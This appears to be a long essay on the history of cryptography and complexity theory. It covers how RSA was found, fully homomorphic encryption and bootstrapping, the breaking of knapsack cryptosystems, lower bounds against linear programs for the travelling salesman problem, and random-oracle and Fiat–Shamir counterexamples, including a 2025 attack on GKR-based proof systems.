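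### Proposals that Adleman broke

In their 1976 paper on public-key cryptography, Diffie and Hellman called for a public encryption procedure E and a private decryption procedure D, with D(E(M)) = M for every message M. They had a method for agreeing on a shared key, the same one Williamson had found, but no example of E and D. Ellis had read an earlier paper of theirs and, according to Cocks, remarked that they were at the point where he had started in 1969.

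Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir at MIT began looking for an example, and their friend Leonard Adleman looked for flaws in what they found. Some of their early proposals came from graph theory and combinatorics. Rivest and Shamir broke some of these proposals themselves, and Adleman quickly broke most of the rest. Adleman recalls one clever enough that breaking it took him an evening or two of real research. Other people later discovered and published the same system.

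The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Leonard Adleman* says he broke 42 schemes but gives no source. Rivest and Adleman do not give a number when they describe the search. In *On the growth of cryptography*, Rivest (2026) says only that he and Shamir proposed many methods and "Len broke most of them". The figure may be right, but it is safer to say only that many schemes failed over several months.

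In ACM's *Oral History of Ron Rivest*, Rivest says that the group sometimes got frustrated and tried instead to prove that telling people how to encrypt must also tell them how to decrypt. They failed at that too. As in Lynch's work on shared variables, trying to prove both answers was reasonable because they did not know which was true.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gradually learned from their failed schemes what kind of mathematics they needed. One scheme, which Rivest calls "almost there", used a scrambling function f that restores any message when applied s times, where s is secret. The sender encrypts a message by applying f t times, and the recipient decrypts it by applying f another s − t times. For this to work, both need a fast way to apply f a huge number of times, and nobody else must be able to work out s.

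RSA, which Rivest found after a Passover dinner in April 1977, has a similar hidden cycle. The public key is a product n of two primes p and q, together with an exponent e. The private key is an exponent d chosen so that

ed ≡ 1 (mod (p − 1)(q − 1)).

To encrypt, the sender raises the message to the power e and keeps the remainder after division by n. Raising the result to the power d and again keeping the remainder restores the message. Repeated squaring makes large powers quick to compute, but finding d from the public key appears to require the factors of n. Cocks's method is the special case in which e equals n.

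Adleman could not break RSA, but he was only one person. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number, and estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. A group using thousands of computers did it in 1994. The estimate was wrong and the key was too short, but users could respond by choosing longer keys.

In *The Early Days of RSA*, Rivest admits that the group sometimes thought the problem was impossible. He draws a "meta-theorem" from the experience, that the right mathematics can satisfy any apparently contradictory set of requirements. This is false as a general rule, since virtual black-box obfuscation and completely fair coin tossing also looked achievable and were later proved impossible. Public-key encryption was different in 1977 because the group had tried to find a contradiction and had not found one.

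### Computing on encrypted data

RSA also turned out to let someone who lacks the private key multiply two messages without seeing them. In the small example with N = 33, the messages 2 and 7 encrypt to 8 and 13. Multiplying 8 by 13 gives 104, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and 5 is the encryption of 14.

In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a loan company could keep its encrypted records on somebody else's computer and have that computer answer questions about the records without decrypting them. A scheme that allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted bits can compute any function of them, because every logic circuit can be built from those two operations. Cryptographers call this fully homomorphic encryption.

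The 1978 paper proposed four schemes that allowed addition, and Ernest Brickell and Yacov Yacobi broke all four in 1987. Other schemes were secure as far as anyone knew but did much less. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's could add encrypted bits but not multiply them. Pascal Paillier's, from 1999, could add large numbers. Tomas Sander, Adam Young and Moti Yung's, also from 1999, could handle shallow circuits, but each extra layer made the encrypted result several times longer. Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim's, from 2005, allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication.

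A 1996 theorem by Boneh and Richard Lipton was also discouraging. It showed that, under a number-theoretic assumption, an attacker could break any scheme of this kind much faster than by brute force if the scheme always encrypted a given message the same way. But the theorem did not cover schemes that add randomness to each encryption.

### How noise builds up

Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, gave the first plausible solution in 2009. His scheme used geometric structures called ideal lattices, but a simpler version that he published with Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan in 2010 needs only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, choose random numbers q and r and compute

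c = pq + 2r + m.

The key holder decrypts c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. The term 2r + m is the noise. Without the random r, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of p, and anyone with two of them could usually find p by computing their greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm.

With p = 1001, which is far too small for security, one encryption of the bit 1 is 7 × 1001 + 5 = 7012, and another is 4 × 1001 + 7 = 4011. Their sum has noise 5 + 7 = 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, as it should because 1 + 1 = 0 for bits. Their product has noise 5 × 7 = 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. If we multiply that product by itself, the noise becomes 35 × 35 = 1225. This is larger than p, so dividing by p leaves a remainder of 224, which is even, and decryption gives 0 when the right answer is 1.

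Multiplication is therefore the main problem. Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their lengths in binary digits, or bits. If a fresh encryption has 10 bits of noise and decryption works up to 200 bits, the first four levels of multiplication produce 20, 40, 80 and 160 bits. The fifth would produce 320, which is too many. A larger p would allow more levels, but there would always be a limit.

### Bootstrapping

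The owner of the key could remove the noise by decrypting the result and encrypting it again. The computer doing the work can't have the key, but Gentry realized that decryption is itself a computation, so the computer could carry it out on encrypted data, which he called bootstrapping.

1. The owner encrypts each bit of the secret key and gives these encryptions to the computer.
2. The computer takes a noisy ciphertext c, which encrypts some bit m. It writes decryption as a circuit in which c is already filled in and the bits of the key are the only inputs.
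3. It runs this circuit on the encrypted key bits, using the scheme's own additions and multiplications.
4. Ordinary decryption would have produced m, so the computer obtains a new encryption of m, without ever seeing m or the key.

The noise in the new ciphertext comes only from the encrypted key bits and the calculation in step 3. As long as c could still be decrypted correctly, its old noise has no effect. Whether this helps depends on how many levels of multiplication decryption needs. With the same budget of 200 bits, and ignoring the small amount of noise from additions, there are three possibilities:

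| Levels needed to decrypt | Noise after bootstrapping | Noise after one more multiplication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 bits | 160 bits | The computer can bootstrap again and continue indefinitely |
| 4 | 160 bits | 320 bits | Bootstrapping works but leaves no room to compute |
| 5 | 320 bits | – | Bootstrapping itself gives wrong answers |

A scheme that can evaluate circuits L levels deep needs a decryption procedure at most L − 1 levels deep, so that it can evaluate its own decryption with room for one more operation. Such a scheme can evaluate a circuit of any size, one operation at a time. Cryptographers therefore needed a scheme that could compute a single known function and a little more, instead of one designed to compute everything.

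Gentry's first version did not meet the requirement because its decryption took too many levels. In the whole-number version, the excess levels come from dividing by p, which means multiplying two long numbers. Gentry moved most of this work out of decryption. The owner publishes a long list of numbers and keeps secret which few of them add up to 1/p. Anyone can multiply c by every number on the list in advance. Decryption then only has to select the right products and add them, which takes few enough levels.

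This step required a new assumption, that nobody could find the hidden numbers in the list. Giving out an encryption of the key under itself required another, called circular security. Without circular security, the owner can use a chain of different keys but must decide in advance how deep the computation may go. In 2011 Zvika Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan built a scheme that didn't need the list and was based on learning with errors, one of the standard assumptions later used for iO. Their scheme still needed circular security for unlimited computation.

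The early systems were slow. When Gentry and Halevi implemented a version of the original scheme, one bootstrapping step took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the security level. By 2016 other researchers had cut the time for a single logic operation to under a tenth of a second.

### What was missing from each sketch

Ellis still needed a pair of functions to make his scheme work. Anyone could check whether a candidate pair returned the right message, but could test its security only by attacking it. He wrote in 1970 that his attempts had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times", but he had no way to measure how near they were. Rivest's group was in the same position after Diffie and Hellman's work, so someone who was good at breaking candidate schemes was very valuable to the group.

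Merkle had a complete scheme with a measurable shortcoming. He could calculate how much more work an eavesdropper had to do than the honest parties, so anyone could see whether a new version improved the ratio. But nothing in the puzzles suggested how to improve it, and the later theorems showed that a large improvement would need a different kind of mathematics.

Gentry's requirement was easier to check than either of these. He could count the levels in a candidate scheme's decryption procedure and compare that count with the number the scheme could handle, before anyone tried to attack it. He also had a proof that meeting the requirement was enough. When his first scheme fell short, he knew by how much and could work on simplifying decryption. The scheme's security still rested on unproved assumptions, as RSA's does. Sketches of safety arguments for AI debate also have missing parts, and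 they deserve more confidence where someone can state the missing part as a condition to prove or check by calculation.

Such a precise requirement would have been most useful before 2009, but Gentry found it in the same project as a scheme that met it. For the previous thirty years, people deciding whether to work on the problem had only the goal and some limited schemes to go on. Between Goldwasser and Micali's scheme and 2005, the number of multiplications these schemes allowed rose from zero to one. Anyone who judged progress by that number would have had little reason to expect it to be unlimited four years later.

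## When the counterexample defeated the whole approach

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an early rival to RSA by disguising an easy arithmetic problem as a hard one. It promised to be much faster, but Adi Shamir broke it in 1982, and other cryptographers soon broke the main repaired versions. Later in the 1980s, an attempt to prove P = NP was also repeatedly found flawed and repaired, until a theorem showed that no repair of the same kind could succeed.

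### Hiding an easy sum

The knapsack problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls picking it from a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP.

A sender can encrypt a message by adding up the numbers on a public list that correspond to its 1s. With an ordinary list, the recipient would find the total as hard to decode as an eavesdropper would. Merkle and Hellman therefore started from a superincreasing list, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. A small example shows how it works:

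1. The recipient chooses the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, a modulus of 61, which is more than the sum of the list, and a multiplier of 17.
2. She multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61. This gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which she publishes.
3. To send 01011, the sender adds the second, fourth and fifth numbers: 51 + 55 + 22 = 128.
4. The recipient multiplies 128 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 is 1 more than a multiple of 61. The remainder is 47.
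5. She finds which secret numbers make up 47. It must include 30, because the other four add up to only 26. That leaves 17, which must include 14, and the last 3 is the second number. The message is 01011.

The real scheme used about 100 numbers of up to 200 bits each, and the recipient also shuffled them. According to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA.

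The evidence about its security was mixed. Shamir had argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure was as hard as solving general knapsack problems. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and the lists people used might be easier. Gilles Brassard had also proved that breaking such a code could not be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists believed.

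The scheme also leaked a little information. In the example, the total 128 is even and the only odd numbers on the public list are 51 and 55, so an eavesdropper knows the message uses both or neither. Nobody found a way to exploit this, but a good code should reveal nothing. Cryptographers had already broken several other knapsack schemes in the late 1970s, and Odlyzko writes that experts were suspicious of knapsacks from the start because it was easy to design one that looked attractive but was insecure.

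### Shamir's attack and Merkle's prizes

In 1976 Merkle circulated a flyer offering $100 to anyone who broke the scheme, and Shamir kept his copy. Shamir found an attack on 20 April 1982 and mailed the flyer back with a seven-page summary, according to Gina Kolata's report in *Science*, which dhp (1982) copied to Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken*. Merkle paid, and told the journalist Dembart that the attack was "undeniably a great breakthrough" (*Secret math code cracked, posing a problem anew*, 1982).

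The attack relies on the fact that multiplying by 18 turns every public number back into a small secret one. For each public number a there is a whole number k such that

18a − 61k = b,

where b is the secret number. Dividing by 61a shows that k/a is very close to 18/61, or about 0.295. For 34, 51 and 58, the fractions are 10/34, 15/51 and 17/58, which are all between 0.293 and 0.295.

An eavesdropper knows only the denominators, but few choices of numerators bring the fractions this close together. In the full-size scheme, cross-multiplying two of the fractions gives two products of about 400 bits each, and for the smallest secret numbers the difference between these products is only about 100 bits long. Five public numbers usually give enough of these close pairs to determine the numerators. Shamir saw that a recent algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra could find them in polynomial time. The attacker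 doesn't know which five public numbers correspond to the smallest secret ones, but can try every choice.

The attacker also doesn't need the original 18 and 61. Any pair with nearly the same ratio may work, such as 23 and 78. Multiplying the public list by 23 and keeping remainders modulo 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is also superincreasing. The same operation turns the total 128 into 58, which is 38 + 17 + 3, so the attacker reads the same message, 01011.

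Shamir had broken one way of hiding an easy knapsack. *Scientific American* reported that he had found a fast way to solve the knapsack problem itself, an error that Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* corrected. Several other ways of hiding an easy knapsack were already available. Hellman had always advised users to repeat the scrambling with new multipliers and moduli, and Shamir and Ronald Graham had independently proposed adding noise to the secret list before scrambling it. The attack did not yet work on either version.

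Shamir predicted "an infinite game" in which each new variant would be broken and someone would propose another. Hellman told Kolata that anyone considering a variant should wait at least a year, but he still recommended repeated scrambling to people using the original scheme. Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break the repeated version. Ernest Brickell collected it in 1984, after breaking a forty-round system in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

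Leonard Adleman broke the Graham–Shamir version. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (1984), Odlyzko broke Shamir's fast signature scheme and simple forms of another Merkle–Hellman scheme, which used products instead of sums. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Bruce Schneier lists many later variants that were broken, generally with the same techniques.

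### What the attacks had in common

Modular multiplication changes the secret numbers but leaves traces of the relations between them. In the original scheme, the trace was a set of fractions that lay unusually close together, and repeating the multiplication left similar fractions. Finding them amounts to finding a short vector in a lattice, the set of all points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. László Lovász had recently devised a fast algorithm for finding fairly short vectors, and in practice it found much shorter ones than it was guaranteed to find.

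Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko then used lattices to attack a message directly, without looking for the hidden list at all. For the small example, they would take these six vectors:

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −34)
(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −51)
(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −58)
(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −55)
(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −22)
(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 128)

Adding the second, fourth, fifth and last vectors gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which is the message followed by a zero. When the public numbers are large, hardly any other combination is as short, so an algorithm that finds short vectors will probably find the message.

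Whether this works depends on the density of the list, which is how many numbers it contains divided by the length in bits of the largest. An attacker who can find shortest vectors can solve most knapsacks with a density below 0.6463. One of the researchers involved, posting to a mailing list as bal (1993), explained that later work raised the limit to 0.9408. With 100 numbers of 200 bits, the Merkle–Hellman scheme had a density of 0.5. A designer could not raise the density far above 1, because two messages might then have the same total.

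Repeated scrambling made this problem worse. Each new modulus had to exceed the sum of all the current numbers, so with 100 numbers, every round made them about six bits longer and lowered the density. The extra rounds were meant to hide the easy list better, but they made the public list more vulnerable to an attack that did not depend on how the easy list was hidden.

Hellman was right that nobody should have relied on a new variant in 1982. The variants were still worth studying briefly, because they already existed and no one knew whether Shamir's attack would extend to them. The case for studying them became much weaker in 1983, when Brickell and, separately, Lagarias and Odlyzko published low-density attacks. After Brickell's second attack in 1984, anyone trying to disguise a superincreasing list by modular multiplication was better off stopping. Another disguise would have needed an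 argument that it left no short vector to find, and designers had none. RSA was also available, so abandoning knapsacks mainly meant accepting slower encryption.

Some work on knapsacks outside that family was still reasonable. *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, by Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest, noted that most of the broken systems had hidden a superincreasing list. Chor and Rivest used a different structure and chose numbers to resist low-density attacks. Odlyzko considered their scheme among the most attractive of the few knapsack schemes that were still unbroken. In 1998, Serge Vaudenay broke it for the sizes Chor and Rivest had proposed.

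### From attacks on lattices to codes built on them

The lattice problems that attackers had used against knapsacks later became one of cryptography's main foundations. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proposed a function much like a knapsack, which takes a public list of random vectors, adds up a chosen subset and keeps the remainders modulo a fixed number. He proved that anyone who could regularly solve a related problem for random lists could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a certain size. Because the list is random, it has no disguised structure for an attacker to uncover.

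Ajtai's proof also addressed the old doubt about NP-completeness by connecting the random cases a code uses to the worst cases of a lattice problem. In 2005, Oded Regev gave a similar proof for learning with errors, one of the assumptions that later supported homomorphic encryption. Designers choose lattices with too many dimensions for known algorithms to find short enough vectors. In 2024, the US standards institute NIST published a lattice-based encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. It was therefore worth studying why knapsacks failed, even though it wasn't worth continuing to repair them.

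Lattice signatures were also patched repeatedly. NTRUSign, published in 2003 after attacks broke two earlier versions, turns a message into a point in space, and the signer uses secret short vectors to find a lattice point near it. The gap between the two points always lies inside a box whose edges are the secret vectors, so a collection of signatures gradually reveals the shape of the box. In 2006 Phong Nguyen and Regev recovered a key from about 400 signatures. One proposed patch added small random shifts to obscure the box, but Léo Ducas and Nguyen broke a version with one shift in 2012, using about 8,000 signatures. Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan had already published a better method in 2008. Their signer picks the nearby point at random from a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same whichever short vectors produced it. They proved, using an idealized hash function,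 that forging a signature would require solving a hard lattice problem. After that, there was little reason to patch NTRUSign again unless its speed was worth giving up the proof.

### Linear programs for the travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Its yes-or-no form is NP-complete, so a fast method would prove P = NP. In the mid-1980s Ted Swart, at the University of Guelph, thought he had found one using linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so Swart only had to express the problem as a linear program of reasonable size.

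The natural program has one variable for each pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. The variables for each city must add up to 2, since a tour enters and leaves it once. Two separate triangles also meet that requirement, so the program needs inequalities to rule them out. It can still have fractional solutions, which use half of one road and half of another and don't correspond to any tour. A correct program would allow only tours and weighted averages of tours, which together form a shape called the travelling salesman polytope.

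Describing that shape directly takes exponentially many inequalities, but extra variables can sometimes make a description much shorter. In *Barriers to P=NP Proofs*, Lipton (2012) illustrates this with a six-faced solid whose shadow has eight sides. Networks that connect n points without any loops also form a polytope with exponentially many faces, but with extra variables, about n³ inequalities can describe it. Swart's plan depended on finding a similarly compact description for tours.

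Swart's first program had about n⁸ variables and constraints, and a revision had about n¹⁰. For n = 20 cities, that is more than 25 billion in the first program and about 10 trillion in the revision. Yannakakis (1991) remarked in *Expressing Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Linear Programs* that it is hard to tell what programs of that size do or do not express. Critics found errors in Swart's method, and after he repaired it, they found more.

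Stephen Gismondi, a former student of Swart's who later worked with him, wrote in a comment under Lipton's post that the two never found a fractional solution at the sizes they could run. Michael Robson had described theoretical counterexamples, but Swart and Gismondi wanted a specific network with no tour that the program would wrongly accept. The best candidate was too large for them to test. Their successful runs were weak evidence for the approach, because the program grows so quickly that they could only run it on small networks.

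### The symmetric bound

Mihalis Yannakakis ended the exchange in 1988 with a theorem that removed the need to examine Swart's programs in detail. A linear program is symmetric if, after any relabelling of the cities, one can rearrange the extra variables so that the set of solutions stays the same. Yannakakis proved that every symmetric program for the travelling salesman polytope has exponential size. Swart's programs were symmetric and had polynomial size, so they had to be wrong.

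The proof starts with perfect matchings, which divide an even number of points into pairs. In a symmetric program with few variables, each variable can depend on only a few points, because otherwise relabelling the points would turn it into too many other variables. If the points are split into two groups of odd size, some pair must join the groups, because an odd number of points cannot be divided into pairs. When the groups are large enough, variables that each depend on only a few points cannot enforce this, and the program accepts a fractional solution in which no pair joins the groups. Yannakakis then showed that a small symmetric program for tours would also give one for matchings.

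Karp and Papadimitriou had already given some evidence against such programs in *On Linear Characterizations of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, where they showed that no NP-complete problem of this type has a tractable description by linear inequalities unless NP = coNP. But P = NP would imply NP = coNP, so their result did not count against the programs for someone who expected to prove P = NP. Yannakakis himself thought linear programming was a reasonable approach for anyone who believed P = NP, since linear programming had also seemed too hard for polynomial time until Khachiyan's result.

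By 1987, Swart's failed revisions were a good reason to demand an explanation of why fractional solutions could not occur, but critics had no general argument that they must occur. The 1988 theorem made stopping clearly the better choice for symmetric programs, but it did not cover programs that treat some cities differently from others. Yannakakis wrote that he did not think asymmetry would help much, and he listed proving this as an open problem.

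### Removing the symmetry condition

Asymmetry can help with some problems. In 2010 Volker Kaibel, Kanstantsin Pashkovich and Dirk Oliver Theis found a polytope of small matchings that has a compact asymmetric program but no compact symmetric one. A compact asymmetric program for the travelling salesman problem was therefore still worth considering, although nobody had a convincing candidate. Samuel Fiorini and four co-authors then ruled it out in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2011).

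They built on another idea from Yannakakis's paper, the slack matrix. This is a table with a row for every inequality that all tours satisfy and a column for every tour. Each entry is the amount by which the tour satisfies the inequality, and it is zero when the tour only just does so. Suppose a program with r inequalities describes the polytope correctly. Every row's inequality then follows from adding up the program's inequalities with weights that are zero or positive. If uᵢₖ is the weight that row i gives to the program's kth inequality, and vₖⱼ is the slack of tour j in that inequality, then

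Sᵢⱼ = uᵢ₁v₁ⱼ + uᵢ₂v₂ⱼ + … + uᵢᵣvᵣⱼ.

None of these terms is negative, so they cannot cancel. The entries where a term is positive form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. Together, the r rectangles must cover all the positive entries of the table without including a zero. If this takes a huge number of rectangles, every correct program is huge, whether or not it is symmetric.

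Fiorini and colleagues used a table, from a related polytope, in which the rows and columns stand for subsets a and b of n objects. Its entries are

(1 − number of objects in both a and b)²,

which is zero exactly when the subsets share one object. A known theorem about communication between two parties shows that exponentially many rectangles are needed. Kaibel and Stefan Weltge later found a simpler count. There are 3ⁿ pairs of subsets with nothing in common, because each object can be in a, in b or in neither. A rectangle that avoids the zeros can cover at most 2ⁿ of these pairs, so it takes at least 1.5ⁿ rectangles. For 100 objects that is about 400 million billion.

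Fitting this table inside the travelling salesman polytope takes about n² cities, so for m cities the bound grows exponentially in √m. *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity* (Rothvoss, 2013) improved it to exponential in m. Not everyone who settled the question had set out to do so. Sebastian Pokutta, one of Fiorini's co-authors, told Lipton that he had been working on communication complexity and noticed the connection to Yannakakis's paper.

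Rothvoss's main result shows how far these theorems are from proving that P differs from NP. Jack Edmonds found a fast algorithm for perfect matchings in 1965, yet Rothvoss proved that the perfect matching polytope has no small linear program either. The bounds rule out small linear programs for a problem's polytope, and these can be impossible even when computers solve the problem easily.

They also leave a gap, since a linear program might represent tours without projecting to the standard polytope. *On modeling hard combinatorial optimization problems as linear programs* (2019) uses this gap to dispute the claim that small programs are impossible in every form. The logical point is correct, and Yannakakis had made a similar one. He showed that if P equals NP, small linear programs can separate networks that have a tour from those that do not. But finding such a program would be as hard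 as proving P = NP by any other means.

Lipton warns that an unusual encoding may not escape the theorem, because adding variables and constraints may convert it into a standard one. He advises looking for a clear new idea rather than a loophole. After 2012, anyone trying to describe the travelling salesman polytope with a compact program was better off stopping, whether or not P equals NP.

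## Using a method whose counterexample still stands

Cryptographers gave up on Merkle and Hellman's knapsacks because attackers kept breaking the systems themselves. They still use the random oracle method, a way of arguing for a protocol's security, even though three cryptographers proved in 1998 that it can fail completely. Nobody has answered their counterexample, and most cryptography in use still depends on the method.

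### Proofs about a perfect hash function

Many protocols use a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short, random-looking one. It is hard to prove such protocols secure, because a real hash function is a fixed public program and its outputs are not random at all. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out a way around this:

1. The designer imagines that everyone, including the attacker, can consult a random oracle. It answers each new question with a random string and gives the same answer if anyone repeats the question. The designer proves the protocol secure in this imaginary setting.
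2. Programmers replace the oracle with a real hash function, and everyone gets its code.

The proof covers only the first step, where the attacker can only ask for one hash at a time. A real attacker has the hash function's program and can build it into other programs. Bellare and Rogaway warned that their proofs did not guarantee real security, but many people still believed that such a proof ruled out any flaw in the protocol's own structure. If that were true, an attack would have to exploit a weakness in one particular hash function, and programmers could switch to a better one.

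### A signature scheme that gives away its key

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi refuted that belief in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) by constructing a digital signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

The construction starts with a single family of hash functions. A public seed s, picked at random during setup, selects one member, fₛ. The construction then adds a rule to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer computes the hash of m and compares it with fₘ(m), the result of hashing m with m itself as the seed. If the two are equal, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise it signs as usual.

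With a random oracle, the hash of m is independent of fₘ(m). If hashes are 256 bits long, the two match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ for any given message, so the extra rule does no harm. But if programmers use fₛ as the hash function, an attacker who knows s can ask for a signature on the message s. The signer then compares fₛ(s) with itself, finds a match, and reveals the key.

Programmers could avoid this attack by picking a different family, so Canetti and colleagues changed the rule to cover all of them. The message now contains a seed and the number i of a program on a list of all programs. The signer checks whether that program, run with that seed, gives the hash of the message. Because the list includes every hash function the programmers could choose, a single scheme now fails for all of them, whereas the earlier argument needed a separate scheme for each.

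The signer might still have to run programs that take longer than any fixed polynomial allows, which a practical scheme cannot do. In the final version, the attacker therefore attaches a short proof that program i gives the right output. The proof uses a system devised by Silvio Micali, in which checking a proof takes far less time than redoing the computation. Micali's proofs also rely on a random oracle, but this doesn't help the signer, because the attacker is proving a true statement, and correct proofs of true statements always pass.

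The same trick works for encryption, and someone could add it to almost any protocol. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme was insecure. They showed that security with an oracle does not guarantee security with a real hash function, which left the security of each existing protocol an open question.

### Three conclusions from one theorem

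The three authors disagreed about what to do with their result, and they ended the paper with a separate conclusion from each.

Ran Canetti thought the random oracle was a bad abstraction. Cryptographers always leave details out of their models, but a protocol that is secure in the model usually has some secure implementation. With a random oracle, it may have none. Canetti also complained that the method loses one of the main benefits of modern cryptography, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the protocol can also solve a well-studied hard problem. After a proof with a random oracle, someone might break every implementation without making any progress on the hard problem.

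Oded Goldreich objected more to the reasoning than to the model. He argued that nobody had ever justified the step from the oracle to a real hash function, so people should not have taken it even before the counterexample. He accepted that the method could serve as a sanity check, since designers should drop a scheme that is insecure even with a perfect hash function. But so many people misread what passing the check means that he suggested leaving these proofs out of published papers for now.

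Shai Halevi wanted to know why the method seemed to work so well, and he did not find pure luck a satisfying explanation. The success might be only apparent, with attacks turning up later, though he thought this would become less likely the longer nobody found one. Or the schemes in use might share some unidentified feature that made them safe. In the meantime, he would "much rather" see standards built on schemes with a proof based on the method than on schemes with no proof.

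Halevi's preference is defensible because it compares two kinds of scheme that people might actually use, and a proof that excludes a large class of attacks is better than no proof. Goldreich warns against a different mistake, treating the proof as a reason to stop looking for attacks.

Practitioners kept using the method. Even Canetti conceded that protocols designed this way were remarkably simple and efficient and had resisted all known attacks. Schemes with stronger proofs tended to be slower or more limited. The counterexample also required a signer that no one would build by accident, one that checks whether a message describes the signer's own hash function and, if so, reveals its key.

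### Removing the verifier

One of the main uses of the method is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. In many interactive proofs, the prover commits to some values and the verifier then tests them with random challenges. Fiat and Shamir replaced each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole conversation alone and publish it for anyone to check. Blockchains depend on this because untrusted outside machines run computations for them, and anyone must be able to verify a proof of the results.

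A cheating prover can keep changing its first message until the hash gives a convenient challenge, but this hardly helps if the hash is a random oracle. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* gives an example in which only one challenge in 2²⁵⁶ lets the prover cheat. After 2⁵⁰ attempts, the chance of hitting it is only 2⁻²⁰⁶. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transformation is secure if the hash function is a random oracle.

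Barak's 2001 zero-knowledge protocol shows how this can go wrong with a real hash function. In a live conversation, a dishonest prover must seal its envelope z before the verifier picks the random string r, so it has almost no chance of sealing the fingerprint of a program that outputs r. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, r is a hash of z and the earlier messages, so the hash function supplies such a program. A dishonest prover can seal that program's fingerprint and then prove any statement, including a false one.

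Programmers kept using Fiat–Shamir despite examples like this. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), Canetti said that "nobody in their right mind" would design a protocol like those in these early attacks, and called the decision to carry on "a leap of faith". But the examples were getting closer to practice. In 2019 James Bartusek and colleagues showed that the standard way of building proofs from hash functions can become insecure under Fiat–Shamir if designers choose the wrong hash function for the prover's commitments.

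### The 2025 attack

In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation was preparing to offer a reward for attacks on Fiat–Shamir when used with Poseidon, a popular hash function. It asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the announcement. Rothblum pointed out that people had known for decades about protocols that fail under Fiat–Shamir whichever hash function is used, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers were unfamiliar with this work. In early 2025 he and Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, who both worked at the foundation, published an attack on a type of proof system already in commercial use.

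Their target was based on GKR, a protocol named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. A prover uses it to show that a program gives a certain output on an input that may be partly secret. GKR relies on the sum-check protocol, in which a lying prover goes undetected if the verifier happens to pick one of a few numbers.

A small example shows how a program can make any number unlucky. Suppose a program has two outputs, a and b, and the prover claims that both are 0. To check them together, the verifier picks a random r and asks for

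a(1 − r) + br,

which would be 0 if the claim were true. Now suppose the program can somehow compute r, and outputs a = r and b = r − 1. These can never both be 0, so the claim is false. But r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r is always 0. With r = 10, for instance, the outputs are 10 and 9, and the check gives −90 + 90. Everything the prover has to show from then on is true.

In a live conversation, the program cannot compute r, because the verifier picks it afterwards. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of the program's fingerprint, its public input, the claimed output and a commitment to the secret input. An attacker who computed r and then wrote it into the program would change the fingerprint, and therefore r. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov avoided this by putting the hash function in the program. The attacker supplies the program's fingerprint as part of the secret input, and the program computes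 r as it runs.

They could also hide this inside a useful program. Quanta Magazine describes a program that grades homework. The altered version gives exactly the same grades as the original, but an attacker can use it to prove that wrong answers received the grade "correct".

The 1998 example looked contrived because Canetti and colleagues had to design their signer specially to examine a program supplied by the attacker. A proof system for general computation does this in normal use, and the ability is now one of its attractions.

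### What it broke and what it left alone

The attack applies to non-interactive versions of GKR that commit to a secret input and accept programs able to compute the system's hash function. Whichever hash function the system uses, an attacker can construct a program, tailored to that function, for which the system accepts a false statement.

The attacker has to get a specially written program accepted, so there is no obvious way to attack a signature scheme that only proves knowledge of a secret key. The attack therefore does not show that Fiat–Shamir is insecure everywhere. It also does not break GKR with a live verifier or reveal a weakness in Poseidon or any other hash function.

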